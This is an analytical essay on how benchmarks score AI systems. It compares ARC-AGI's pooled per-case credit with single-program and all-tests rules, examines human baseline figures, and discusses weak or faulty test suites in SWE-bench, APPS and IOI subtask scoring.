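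The early ARC-AGI-2 scores are harder to explain. Chollet and colleagues report 0.9% and 3.0% for some models on the semi-private set, which has 120 tasks. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of solved tasks, even if models can earn halves or thirds of a task. Giving each test output equal weight doesn't explain the 0.9% either, unless the 120 tasks have more than 210 outputs in total. Perhaps some runs left a few tasks unscored.

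For a current system near the top of the scale, the difference is a few points. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, equivalent to solving 115 of 120 tasks. If that score includes partial credit and every miss was one output of a task with two test cases, ten tasks were incomplete, and the all-outputs rule would give 91.7%.

### Why ARC allows two attempts, and when pooling helps

In its launch post, ARC Prize explains that some tasks are explicitly ambiguous and need two guesses. A second guess also protects solvers from unintended ambiguities and from mistakes in the data. Whether this justifies pooling depends on where the ambiguity is.

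Suppose the worked examples fit two different rules, and the stored answers to both test cases follow one of them. A solver who notices the ambiguity can make one complete attempt under each rule. One of those attempts will be right on both cases, so a second attempt is enough to handle the ambiguity without pooling answers across attempts.

Pooling does help if each test case has its own ambiguity. With two test inputs, the border colour might be unclear in one and the output size in the other. If each ambiguity has two defensible answers, there are four combinations, and two complete attempts can cover only two of them. A solver who has spotted both ambiguities would have an even chance of getting one attempt entirely right. With two separate tries for each input, the same solver can submit both answers to each ambiguity and is sure to succeed. For *m* test cases with one such ambiguity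 each, two complete attempts succeed with probability 2/2<sup>*m*</sup>, while separate tries always succeed.

Similarly, a solver who knows the rule but miscopies a cell of A on the first try and a cell of B on the second has still worked out the puzzle. If each grid independently has a 10% risk of a slip on each try, a solver who knows the rule completes a two-case task in two tries 98.0% of the time with pooling and 96.4% without.

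P1 and P2 benefit from pooling for a worse reason. P1 makes a reasonable guess about the output size, since the worked examples don't establish whether it is always 2×2. P2 gets the size right but looks for the colour in only one column. Neither program contains the correct rule, yet the pair receives full marks because the two mistakes affect different test cases. A scorer who sees only the output grids can't distinguish this from a slip.

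A rule against pooling would also be hard to apply to the official results. The software counts attempts per test pair, and the models return grids, so a model's first answer on A may have no connection to its first answer on B. A scorer could match answers by order, but that would be arbitrary. Programs avoid this problem because the same code produces both grids.

### The human comparison

Under its testing policy, ARC Prize aims to test people and AI systems by the same procedure, and both get two tries per test input. But the scores it compares are of different kinds. An AI system's score comes from one system that was tested on every task, while the best-known human score on ARC-AGI-2, 100%, comes from many people who each saw a small part of the benchmark.

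*ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people took the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and scored 97% and 98%. Between them they solved every task, so both solved the same 95%. The launch post for ARC-AGI-2 lists a human panel of "at least 2 humans" at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2. That 98% is a separate result, for the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

For the second version, ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Diego and kept a candidate task only if enough of them could do it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* repository describes the evaluation tasks as "solved pass@2 by at least two humans". Chollet and colleagues give a weaker condition, that at least two people had to solve one or more of the task's test pairs within their first two attempts. A task with two test pairs could therefore pass even if two people solved one pair and nobody solved the other, though nobody would have solved that task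 under the repository's own definition.

The same paper describes a final check in which two independent testers "completed" every task in the three evaluation sets. The paper doesn't define "completed", but if it means solving all of a task's test pairs, the final sets meet the stronger condition. The distinction doesn't matter for tasks with a single test pair, which were about two thirds of the candidates.

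Even under the stronger condition, the 100% reflects how ARC Prize selected the tasks. It removed every task that too few people had solved, so the score on the remaining tasks had to be 100%. No individual needs to score close to that. If ten people each have an independent 50% chance of solving a task, at least two will solve it 98.9% of the time. Very hard tasks can also pass the rule by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task, there is still about a 26% chance that at least two of nine testers will solve it.

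The same effect appears when several AI systems are counted together. Chollet and colleagues report that the best entry in the 2020 contest scored 20%, while 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one team. The 49% combines all the teams' results, so it is not the score of any single system. An individual's average is a closer human counterpart to a model's score than a combined figure is, and ARC Prize has published several such averages.

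| Average | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 60% | Human panel average for ARC-AGI-2 in the launch post |
| 62% | All attempts at candidate test pairs, 8,277 successes in 13,405 |
| 66% | Public evaluation tasks, according to the data repository |
| 66% | Attempted test pairs, in the paper's summary of the human results |
| 75% | Human attempts grouped by task, in the same summary |

The rate by task is higher than the rate by test pair, which is odd because solving a whole task is at least as hard as solving any one of its pairs. The 75% may count partly solved tasks as successes, or the tasks with several pairs may have been harder and counted for more in the average by test pair. GPT-6.2's 95.8% is far above both averages but below the 100% in the panel row.

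One critic has argued that the true average for the semi-private set is 53% or lower. The critic took an average of about 4.8 solvers per task from a chart in the technical paper and divided it by nine or ten testers, the approximate average per task reported in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The later paper, however, gives a range of two to ten people per task, and its totals of 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test pairs come to about 7.3 attempts per pair. With 7.3 testers, 4.8 solvers would mean an average of 66%, the same as the repository's figure for the public tasks. But the 7.3 covers all the candidate tasks, and the semi-private ones may have had more testers. The critic is right that the entry rule accepted partly solved tasks, but the 53% depends on a number of testers that ARC Prize's own figures leave in doubt.

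All these averages may understate what people can do. Chollet and colleagues counted any view of a task lasting more than five seconds as an attempt, so a tester who looked at a puzzle briefly and moved on could add a failure. Testers often had good reason to leave a hard puzzle for an easier one, because they had only 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they got right, on top of a fixed payment.

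## Requiring one program to solve every test case

Under the single-program rule, a group of attempts gets credit for a task only if one program in the group solves every test case. P1 and P2 therefore get no credit for the small ARC puzzle, because neither program solves both test cases, whereas per-case credit gives the pair full marks. Programming benchmarks normally use the single-program rule, and a few ARC studies have used it for systems that write programs.

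### "Some" and "every" in a different order

The table defines three scores for a group *G* of *k* attempts at one task and applies them to three pairs of programs from the shared example.

| Score of the group | Definition | P1, P2 | P1, P4 | P1, P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *z*(*G*), per-case credit | share of test cases that some attempt solves | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| *a*(*G*), all cases required | 1 if for every case some attempt solves it, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
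| *s*(*G*), single program | 1 if some attempt solves every case, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The definitions of *a* and *s* use the same words in a different order, which changes their meaning. For each question, a quiz team may have a member who knows the answer, even if no member knows all the answers.

The single-program score can never exceed the per-case score. If *s*(*G*) = 1, one attempt solves every case, so every case has an attempt that solves it, and *a*(*G*) and *z*(*G*) are both 1. If *s*(*G*) = 0, the other two can't be lower, since no score is negative. Likewise *a*(*G*) = 1 means that all the cases have a solver, so *z*(*G*) = 1. Every group therefore satisfies

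*s*(*G*) ≤ *a*(*G*) ≤ *z*(*G*),

and averaging over groups and then over tasks preserves the order. The proof does assume that both benchmark scores weight tasks equally. A per-case score that weights every test output equally can come out lower than the single-program score, because single-case tasks count for less in it.

The difference between *z* and *s* comes from removing partial credit (*z* to *a*) and then removing pooling (*a* to *s*). The three scores can differ only on tasks with more than one test case.

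The pass@k estimator gives the single-program score from stored samples when only programs that solve every test case count as successes. In the shared example, only P3 solves every case, so the score at *k* = 2 is 1 − 3/6 = 1/2.

| *k* | Per-case credit | All cases required | Single program | Part due to partial credit | Part due to pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
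| 2 | 11/12 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With one attempt there are no results to pool, so the gap between the two scores comes entirely from partial credit, while with three attempts it comes entirely from pooling. When a paper reports both scores at several values of *k*, a reader can use this pattern to tell which one caused the gap.

### ArcMemo under both rules

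Ho and colleagues drew 100 puzzles at random from the 400 in ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set and had OpenAI's o4-mini write a Python program for each. They preferred programs to grids because code gives a system more to learn from and lets it check its solutions on the worked examples. Using programs also made it possible to require that one program solve every test case in a puzzle.

Ho and colleagues compared four settings. The baseline had no memory. The "cheatsheet" setting, adapted from an earlier system, gave the model a single running document of problem-solving notes, which was frozen for the test. ArcMemo-OE stored short pairs of a situation and a suggestion. ArcMemo-PS stored ideas written like program routines, with typed inputs and outputs, so that the model could recombine them. Both ArcMemo memories started from hand-written solutions to training puzzles. The researchers ran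 each setting three times and also recorded scores after one and two retries with feedback.

The table gives the scores without retries, first under the official per-case rule and then under the single-program rule.

| Setting | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.33 → 46.00 | 55.17 → 54.67 | 59.50 → 59.00 |
| Cheatsheet | 47.50 → 47.33 | 57.67 → 57.67 | 64.00 → 64.00 |
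| ArcMemo-OE | 48.00 → 48.00 | 56.67 → 56.67 | 61.00 → 61.00 |
| ArcMemo-PS | 49.33 → 49.00 | 59.33 → 59.00 | 63.50 → 63.00 |

Including the retries, there are 36 such comparisons. The score falls in 20, by at most half a point, and stays the same in 16.

Ho and colleagues introduce strict scoring as the alternative to letting different attempts solve different test cases. But such pooling can't explain the drops at *k* = 1, where each group has only one program. It doesn't explain the drops at *k* = 3 either. The three runs form a single group, and a puzzle completed only by pooling would earn a full point under the official rule and nothing under the strict one. The largest gap at *k* = 3 is half a point, so no puzzle was completed that way.

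Two runs could still have solved different test cases of a puzzle that the third run solved outright, since such a puzzle would leave no gap at *k* = 3. The scores of the individual runs rule this out too. No run lost more than half a point under the strict rule, which is one puzzle with one of its two cases right, and no setting had more than two runs that lost half a point. Wherever there were two, the gap at *k* = 3 was half a point. If those two runs had solved different cases of the same puzzle, the gap would have been zero if the third run solved it and a full point if it didn't. So in these data the single-program rule removed only partial credit.

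The effect is so small partly because few ARC-AGI-1 tasks have more than one test case. *CodeIt* (Butt, Manczak and colleagues, 2024) counts 412 test examples in the same 400-task evaluation set. On that count, at most 12 tasks have several test cases, and a random 100 tasks would include about three of them. Such tasks could be much more common in ARC-AGI-2. Its 120 public tasks have 172 test inputs, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), so as many as 52 tasks could have more than one. If a system completed all 52 by pooling alone, the choice of rule would change its score by 43 points. Nothing suggests that real systems come near that limit, but ArcMemo's half-point difference on ARC-AGI-1 can't be used to estimate the effect on ARC-AGI-2.

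The strict rule never reverses the order of two ArcMemo settings, but it does affect the paper's claim that ArcMemo-PS beats the baseline at every combination of attempts and retries. The claim holds for all nine combinations under the official rule and for eight under the strict rule. The exception is one retry with *k* = 1, where both settings score 57.67, having each solved 173 puzzles over three runs of 100. The official scores put ArcMemo-PS ahead there by 58.00 to 57.83, a difference of half a puzzle over the three runs. For the headline comparison, two attempts without retries, strict scoring widens the lead of ArcMemo-PS from 4.17 points to 4.33.

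Chance affects this comparison more than the scoring rule does. In the strict tie, the baseline's three runs solved 57, 55 and 61 puzzles, and those of ArcMemo-PS solved 58, 60 and 55. Across the study, the standard deviation between single runs of the same setting is mostly between one and four points. This noise affects the difference between two settings but not the difference between the rules, because both rules score the same programs. With three runs each, neither the official lead of 0.17 points nor the strict tie shows which setting is better.

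### One method for all the cases

The main argument for requiring one program is that each ARC task has a single underlying rule, and a solver that has found it should get every test case right by the same method. A practical argument is that if two programs each work on half the inputs, a user needs to know which one to trust on a new input. Under per-case credit, the scorer accepts whichever output matches the answer key, but a user has no answer key, so the pair is less useful than its score implies.

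Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) made the first of these points in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* with results from GPT-4. They gave the model a few examples of a hidden rule and tested it on unseen examples in two ways. In direct prediction, the model produced each output separately. In the other method, it proposed rules and revised them against the examples, and software then applied the best rule to every unseen input. They reported raw accuracy (the average share of unseen examples solved) and task accuracy (the share of tasks with every unseen example solved).

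| Dataset | Direct prediction, raw | Written rule, raw | Direct prediction, task | Written rule, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating made-up commands into action sequences | 61.7% | 93.3% | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Operations on lists of numbers | 65.1% | 71.2% | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| MiniARC (5×5 grid puzzles) | 33.1% | 18.7% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Which method looks better on MiniARC depends on the score. Direct prediction gets far more individual grids right, while written rules fully solve slightly more tasks. Qiu and colleagues preferred task accuracy as a measure of induction, since a model that predicts each output separately may get some right without following the underlying rule.

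However, the gap between the two accuracies doesn't prove that. A solver who knows the rule but slips on one output in ten will get ten outputs in a row right only 35% of the time. Software that applies a written rule makes no such slips. Whole-task scoring therefore favours written rules because they are consistent and because a computer carries them out, but only their consistency has to do with understanding the task.

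A single program can also contain several methods. Joining P1 and P2 with an "if" gives a program that fills a grid of the input's size with the colour in the left column if there is one, and otherwise finds the colour anywhere in the input and returns a 2×2 grid of it. This program reproduces all three worked examples and solves both test cases, so it passes the single-program rule. But it doesn't implement the task's rule, because it would return a 2×2 grid for a 3×3 input with one coloured cell in the centre.

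The single-program rule makes it harder to pass by stitching together programs that solve different test cases, because the combined program must choose a branch based on the input. Pooling instead credits any program whose output matches the answer key for a given case. But only more test cases can show whether the combined program chooses correctly in general. On a task with one test case, the single-program rule provides no more evidence of generality than per-case credit does.

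### How ARC studies have applied it

Butt and colleagues applied the rule to a small language model that wrote programs in a special-purpose language for grids. They ranked each task's programs by how many worked examples they reproduced, broke ties in favor of shorter programs, and ran the top three on the test inputs. A task counted as solved only if a single one of those programs got every test output right. They describe this as ARC's own procedure, but it was stricter, because ARC at the time allowed three tries for each test input separately.

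Their system solved 59 of the 400 tasks. To compare their results with another study's, they also scored each test example as a separate task and allowed one try instead of three. The system again solved 59, this time out of 412. The two changes may have cancelled out, since scoring examples separately can only help a system and allowing fewer tries can only hurt it. The matching counts therefore don't show that the rules are equivalent.

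Ruling out partial credit is different from requiring a single program, as a more recent example shows. *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) uses four kinds of agent to write Python for ARC-AGI-2 and scores the results as strictly right or wrong. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system solved 94 of the 120 public tasks with one submission and 104 with two. Binary scoring rules out partial credit in both cases. A single submission must therefore get every test output right, but with two submissions a scorer still has to decide whether correct outputs from each can be combined.

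ARC Prize's official score gives partial credit, as Nguyen and Trinh confirm for ARC-AGI-2. But Chollet and colleagues report that when the foundation sorted the ARC-AGI-2 tasks into sets of equal difficulty, it used the proportion of people who got all of a task's test pairs right.

### Passing every test in programming benchmarks

*PromptCoT 2.0* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) and many other papers use LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, and count a problem as solved only if one program passes every test. The second paper also reports the average share of tests passed, but only as a supplement.

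Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, write the rule as a formula. If a model's program for problem *s* passes *p*<sub>*s*</sub> of its *t*<sub>*s*</sub> tests, then

pass@1 = (100/|*S*|) · Σ<sub>*s*</sub> **1**[*p*<sub>*s*</sub> = *t*<sub>*s*</sub>],

where *S* is the set of problems and the bracket equals 1 if the two numbers match and 0 if they don't. Their benchmark, P2NPCBench, pairs NP-complete problems, for which no fast general algorithm is known, with near-twins that do have one. Colouring a map with three colours so that neighbours differ is NP-complete, for instance, while doing it with two is easy. Averaged over 12 models, the score was 35.4% on the NP-complete problems and 63.8% on the easier twins.

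The same study suggests that the all-tests rule withholds little credit from programs that nearly work. Models failed 64.6% of the NP-complete problems, and their programs failed 60.9% of the individual tests on them. The figures for the easier twins were 36.2% and 37.6%. If most failing programs had missed just a test or two, the share of failed problems would be much higher than the share of failed tests. The comparison is rough because the two percentages weight the problems differently, but it fits the causes of failure that Sayeedi and colleagues found. Crashes made up 44.1% of the failed tests on the NP-complete problems. Nearly half of all crashes came from syntax or indentation errors, and a program with a syntax error fails every test.

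### Tests that let wrong programs through

Passing every test shows only that a program works on the inputs the test writers thought to include. For example, a faulty program for finding the second-largest number in a list can pass every test if the largest number never appears twice in any of the test lists.

The largest recent measurement of this problem uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people had checked for quality. The projects' own developers wrote the original tests to confirm one particular fix. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected the 11,041 passing patches (proposed code changes) that the top 30 systems had produced by the end of 2025, then added tests in two stages.

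In the first stage, GPT-5 wrote tests for each issue. Code analysis then identified lines that the fix affected but no test had run, and the model wrote more tests to reach them. In the second stage, the model wrote deliberately incorrect patches that still passed the existing tests, then added a new test to catch each one. Systems' scores fell by an average of 11.30 percentage points after the first stage and 14.56 after both.

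The added tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.78% of those that had passed. The leading system fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and dropped to fifth place, while a system that had scored 77.40% took the lead with 65.40%. When a patch must pass every test, adding tests can lower a score but never raise it, so a decline was to be expected. The changes in rank are more informative because they show that the weak original tests had inflated some systems' scores more than others'.

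One issue required passing a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches passed without converting other values to text. They failed when a new test supplied a password that wasn't text. Whether all 25 were wrong is debatable, since a maintainer could say that nobody had asked for numeric passwords. Other rejections were clearer. Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 of the rejections to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

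Tests written to judge many people's programs seem to accept fewer faulty ones. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined 20,375 C++ programs accepted by AtCoder, a programming contest site. New tests written by a coding agent exposed 589 (2.9%) as faulty. That is a minimum, because the audit dropped any program that failed only on inputs outside the problem's stated limits and didn't look for replacement inputs. Both the 2.9% and the 19.78% are shares of accepted work that turned out to be faulty, but they come from different kinds of programs and problems.

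*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measures the share of known wrong programs that pass all the tests. Extra tests for 257 problems reduced the average share from 8.27% to 2.11%. The number of problems on which more than 5% of wrong programs passed fell from 81 to 27. These rates can't be compared directly with the previous two, which are shares of accepted programs.

ARC tasks have far fewer test cases than programming problems, so an unsound program has a better chance of passing them all. The organisers of the 2025 Google Code Golf Championship faced this problem when they asked for the shortest Python programs that solve the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. If they had checked entries only on the published grids, programs could have passed by storing those grids in a compact form. *ARC-GEN* (2025) describes the generator they used to create hundreds of extra examples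 per puzzle, 100,000 in all. An entry had to get every one of them right. The combination of P1 and P2 would probably fail such a check.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Under an all-tests rule, adding tests makes a correct program more likely to fail, because a single faulty test is enough to reject it. If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly rejecting a given correct program, independently of the others, the program fails with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>*m*</sup> on *m* tests, which is 4.9% for 50 tests and 17.3% for 190. If the score were instead the share of tests passed, one faulty test among 50 would lower it by only two points out of a hundred.

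Tests are sometimes faulty. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) discusses examples from OpenAI's audit of hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which distinguishes narrow tests from wide ones. A narrow test accepts only one way of writing the fix. One issue in the pylint project is a request for type hints in diagrams, but its tests import a helper function called get_annotation that isn't mentioned in the issue, so a programmer who adds the type hints without a function of that name fails. A wide test checks for behaviour that isn't requested in the issue.

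More attempts help little when a test is narrow. A model can write a hundred correct fixes and still fail if none of them uses the name the test requires. A model that saw the project's real code in training may well use that name, and passing the test then reflects memory. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), which sets out criteria for detecting such tests, gives the example of an issue that says only that saving a user with an emoji in the name causes a crash. The test calls a private function instead of the save function and requires a question mark in place of the emoji, so a fix that stores the emoji correctly would fail.

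The SWE-ABS tests had this defect too. The researchers inspected all 500 issues by hand and found 53 with added tests that were tied to details of the reference fix. They repaired those tests before calculating the main results. If the 53 issues are given no added tests, the tests for the other issues still reject 1,683 patches (15.2%) and lower scores by an average of 11.22 points. The repaired tests therefore account for at most about a quarter of the effect, though the researchers themselves judged the remaining tests to be fair.

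One safeguard against faulty tests is a collection of programs already known to be correct. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* describes a problem on which the new tests caught 26 wrong programs but also rejected three that had been labeled correct. After manual inspection, those three labels were judged to be wrong. But if a single new test rejects many trusted programs that the other tests accept, the test is more likely to be wrong than the programs. Sayeedi and colleagues use another safeguard for problems with several acceptable answers. Their software checks whether an answer satisfies the problem's conditions, so a program doesn't need to match one stored output.

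The all-or-nothing rule is even harsher when each task builds on the last. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a coding agent extends its own program through a series of checkpoints, and the tests from earlier checkpoints still apply. One early mistake can reduce the score at every later checkpoint to zero, even if the later work is sound. The benchmark also reports a score that ignores the earlier tests, which helps distinguish old mistakes from new ones.

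### Second hypotheses and systems that return grids

The single-program rule can also be too strict for ambiguous tasks, which are the reason ARC allows a second guess. Two programs can cover two readings of a whole task, but they may not be enough when each test case has its own ambiguity. This problem affects only some of the tasks with several test cases, and a benchmark's designers could remove the ambiguity by adding a worked example or accepting both answers.

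A more serious limitation is that many ARC systems produce no program to score. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes a procedure in which a small neural network predicts an output for each of about 880 altered versions of a test input, and the predictions with the most votes become the submissions. Each test input has its own vote, so the winning predictions for two inputs may come from different alterations.

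Systems that produce both grids and programs are no easier to score. Nguyen and Trinh had a reasoning model write an answer grid and then a Python program, and their software checked the program on the worked examples. The program could supply the second answer, so one of a task's two submissions might come from a program while the other did not. In PoTRE, all four agents write Python, but the component that combines their work returns a grid and may correct a candidate answer or derive a new one. Applying the single-program rule to the agents' scripts would score something other than what the system submits.

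For systems that output grids instead of programs, the nearest substitute for the single-program rule is to allow one answer per test input and require every answer to be correct. At *k* = 1, this all-cases score equals the single-program score for systems that write programs. It requires only grids, so it can be used to compare both kinds of system. But two correct grids from a grid system don't show that the same method produced both.

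## Adding up solve rates over cases and attempts

Under the single-program rule, three of the four programs for the small ARC puzzle earn nothing, although each of them gets one test case right. The *accumulated solve rate* counts those successes. Every attempt faces every test case, and the score is the share of these trials that succeed. If there are *n* attempts, and *c*<sub>*t*</sub> of them solve test case *t* in the set *T*, then

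accumulated solve rate = (1/(*n* · |*T*|)) · Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *c*<sub>*t*</sub>.

Three programs solve A and two solve B, so the rate for the puzzle is 5/8. No single program has to solve the whole puzzle, and it doesn't matter which program solved which case. The result equals per-case credit at *k* = 1.

Ho and colleagues list "accumulating test case solve rates" among the alternatives to ARC's official scoring that they tried on ArcMemo. The 2025 version of their paper doesn't define the phrase, and its table of alternative scores covers only the single-program rule. They may have meant the mean just defined, or a running total that counts a case as solved once any attempt has solved it. With three runs and equally weighted puzzles, the mean would equal the official score at *k* = 1, and the running total would equal the official score at *k* = 3. The paper reports both official scores,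 so a separate table would have added nothing under either reading.

### A mean and a running total

The two readings change differently as attempts accumulate. The table adds the four programs one at a time, in the order P1, P4, P3, P2.

| Attempts so far | Successes | Mean | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P1, P4 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P1, P4, P3 | 4 of 6 | 2/3 | 1 |
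| P1, P4, P3, P2 | 5 of 8 | 5/8 | 1 |

The running total cannot fall, because a later failure doesn't undo an earlier success. The mean falls when P2 is added, because P2 solves half the cases and the earlier programs averaged two thirds.

Suppose a model solves case *t* with probability *p*<sub>*t*</sub> on each independent try. The expected mean is then the average of the *p*<sub>*t*</sub>, however many attempts the model makes. Making four times as many attempts halves the standard error of the mean. The expected running total after *n* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>*t*</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>, which grows with *n* as pass@k does. With probabilities of 3/4 for case A and 1/2 for case B, the expected running total is 0.63 after one attempt, 0.84 after two and 0.97 after four, while the expected mean stays at 0.63. A running total can therefore only be interpreted alongside the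 number of attempts, while means are comparable even when one system had three attempts and another had ten.

The mean can also favour a system that never solves the puzzle. Suppose one system writes P4 every time, and another writes a fully correct program one time in four and otherwise gets both cases wrong. The first has a mean of 1/2 and the second an expected mean of 1/4, but only the second ever solves the puzzle. The second is clearly better for someone who can check the answers.

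### Two tasks of unequal size

To turn these rates into a benchmark score, the scorer has to decide whether to give equal weight to each task or to each test case. The next table adds a second task, which has one test case, to the small puzzle. Two systems made four attempts at each task. System X wrote the four programs in the shared example, and system Y did worse than X on the puzzle but better on the second task.

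| System | Puzzle with two test cases | Task with one test case | Tasks weigh equally | Test cases weigh equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 43.8% | 50.0% |
| Y | 2 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 50.0% | 41.7% |

Y leads if tasks weigh equally, and X leads if test cases do. The results are the same in both columns.

Weighting tasks equally makes sense if a task's test cases are repeated measurements of one ability, since measuring an ability twice doesn't make it twice as important. However, equal task weights make each test case count for more in a task with fewer test cases. Weighting test cases equally avoids this, but then a task's weight depends on how many tests somebody happened to write for it.

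### Partial credit for weak coding models

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 Python problems from programming websites, half of them for testing, and reported two scores. The *test-case average* is the share of tests that a model's program passes on each problem, averaged over problems. *Strict accuracy* is the share of problems on which the program passes every test. Both scores weight problems equally. The test problems have 21.2 tests on average but some have only two, so in the test-case average, one test in a two-test problem counts about ten times as much as one in a problem with the average number.

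| Model | Test-case average, all problems | Strict accuracy, all problems | Test-case average, competition problems | Strict accuracy, competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 6.16% | 0.40% | 4.37% | 0.00% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 7.96% | 0.68% | 5.05% | 0.00% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 10.15% | 1.12% | 6.54% | 0.00% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 0.55% | 0.06% | 0.21% | 0.00% |

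GPT-3 did badly partly because, unlike the others, it had no additional training on APPS. On the competition problems, the hardest fifth of the test set, strict accuracy doesn't distinguish the four models, but the test-case average ranks them plausibly. Hendrycks and colleagues included the average because they worried that strict accuracy "may currently obscure model improvements", and they expected that later researchers might drop it once models became good enough.

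Chen and colleagues dropped the average over test cases two months later. In their view, it had served only to reduce the variance of the measurements while strict scores were so low. To measure a weak model, they instead drew 1,000 programs per problem and kept the strict criterion. Codex solved competition problems in 0.02% of attempts, so a single attempt at each of the 1,000 competition problems would most likely have shown zero. Accumulating solve rates over attempts alone can therefore give fine distinctions without giving credit for partly correct programs, provided that sampling takes little compute and the model succeeds at least occasionally.

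Hendrycks and colleagues also gave each model five attempts per problem and kept the best. This gave the smallest GPT-2 a test-case average of 10.75%, above the larger GPT-2's 7.96% with one attempt. With five attempts each, the larger model was ahead again, at 13.48%. Taking the best of several attempts raises a score as a running total does, so models must be compared using the same number of attempts.

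The APPS results also suggest that partial credit can mislead. Both GPT-2 models had a higher test-case average on the interview-level problems than on the easier introductory ones. The average rose from 5.64% to 6.93% for the smaller model and from 7.40% to 9.11% for the larger. Strict accuracy fell, as expected, from 1.00% to 0.33% for the smaller model and from 1.30% to 0.70% for the larger. The models probably weren't better at the harder problems, but more of those problems may have answers that are easy to get by accident.

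Some APPS problems accept only YES or NO. If half the answers are YES, a program that ignores its input and prints YES will pass half the tests, and the test-case average gives it half a point. Strict accuracy gives it nothing as long as at least one answer is NO. With very few tests, however, wrong programs can get credit even under strict accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues read the programs with which GPT-Neo had passed problems with two or three tests. Of the 12 passes on two-test problems, 8 were wrong programs, and of the 6 passes on three-test problems, 1 was. They reported a false-positive rate below 1% because they divided by the hundreds of such problems in the benchmark. That rate is a fair measure of how far the errors can shift the overall score, but half of the 18 passes were wrong programs.

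The danger is greater on harder benchmarks, since a model that can't solve a problem will still write something. *CodeT* (2022), which tests a method for choosing among a model's programs, mentions that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 may have produced many trivial programs for APPS and another set of contest problems because both were too hard for it.

### Best subtask scores in the informatics olympiad

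Programming contests for people have had to deal with trivial programs earning points for much longer. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, a yearly contest for school students, each task is worth up to 100 points. IOI (2010) announced that organisers would divide every task into subtasks of increasing difficulty, and that a submission would earn the points of a fixed-score subtask only by passing all its tests. This rule removes most of the reward for trivial programs. A program that always prints YES fails any subtask that includes a test with the answer NO, and a program that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten yes-or-no tests.

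The contest also has to combine a student's submissions. Under the rules of IOI (2025), a submission's score on a subtask is normally the lowest of its scores on the subtask's tests. The student keeps the best score for each subtask across all submissions, and the task score is the sum. For submissions *i*, subtasks *g* and tests *t*, with *s*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub> as the score of submission *i* on test *t*,

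task score = Σ<sub>*g*</sub> max<sub>*i*</sub> min<sub>*t* in *g*</sub> *s*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub>.

In the rules' example, a task has two subtasks. One submission earns 30 points on the first and 10 on the second, and another earns 0 and 40. The student gets 30 + 40 = 70, although each submission scored only 40 in total.

This is a running total, since a subtask score can only go up, but it limits pooling: different programs may solve different subtasks, but a single program has to pass all the tests within a subtask. P1 and P2 would together earn 100 points if A and B were separate subtasks worth 50 points each, but nothing if A and B were tests in the same subtask. The rule therefore falls between per-case credit and the single-program rule, and how close it is to each depends on how the organisers group the tests.

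Allowing a student to pool results across subtasks is less generous than it looks. Suppose one subtask has short lists as inputs and the other has long ones. A student with a good program for each could join them with one line that checks the length, so refusing to pool the results would mostly test whether the student remembered to add that line. ARC test cases usually have no such sign of which program to use.

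Sources differ by a year on when the rule was introduced. The software manual *Configuring a contest* associates it with the olympiads since 2017 and says that those from 2013 to 2016 used the best single submission. But IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings held in Kazan, Russian Federation* (2016) list it among the most important changes to that August's competition procedures, with the same 70-point example. The minutes date from the event, so 2016 is the better date. Other contests kept the older rule. At the Baltic Olympiad in Informatics (2016), held that May, the task score was the highest total from a single submission, which would have been 40 in the example.

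When scores accumulate over several attempts with feedback, contestants may be tempted to use the feedback to reconstruct the hidden test data. At the 2016 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a student could make up to 100 submissions per task and learn after each one which test had failed first. According to the minutes, delegates argued at length over a proposed ban on reconstructing the test data from this feedback. They voted 53 to 18 to drop the ban as drafted, then 75 to 0 to restore it with better wording. The organisers later noticed a program that chose its outputs according to features of the test data. The 2025 IOI rules cut the limit to 50 submissions. Under those rules, a student cheats by extracting the test data and submitting a program that would solve significantly fewer cases if the organisers swapped in equivalent ones.

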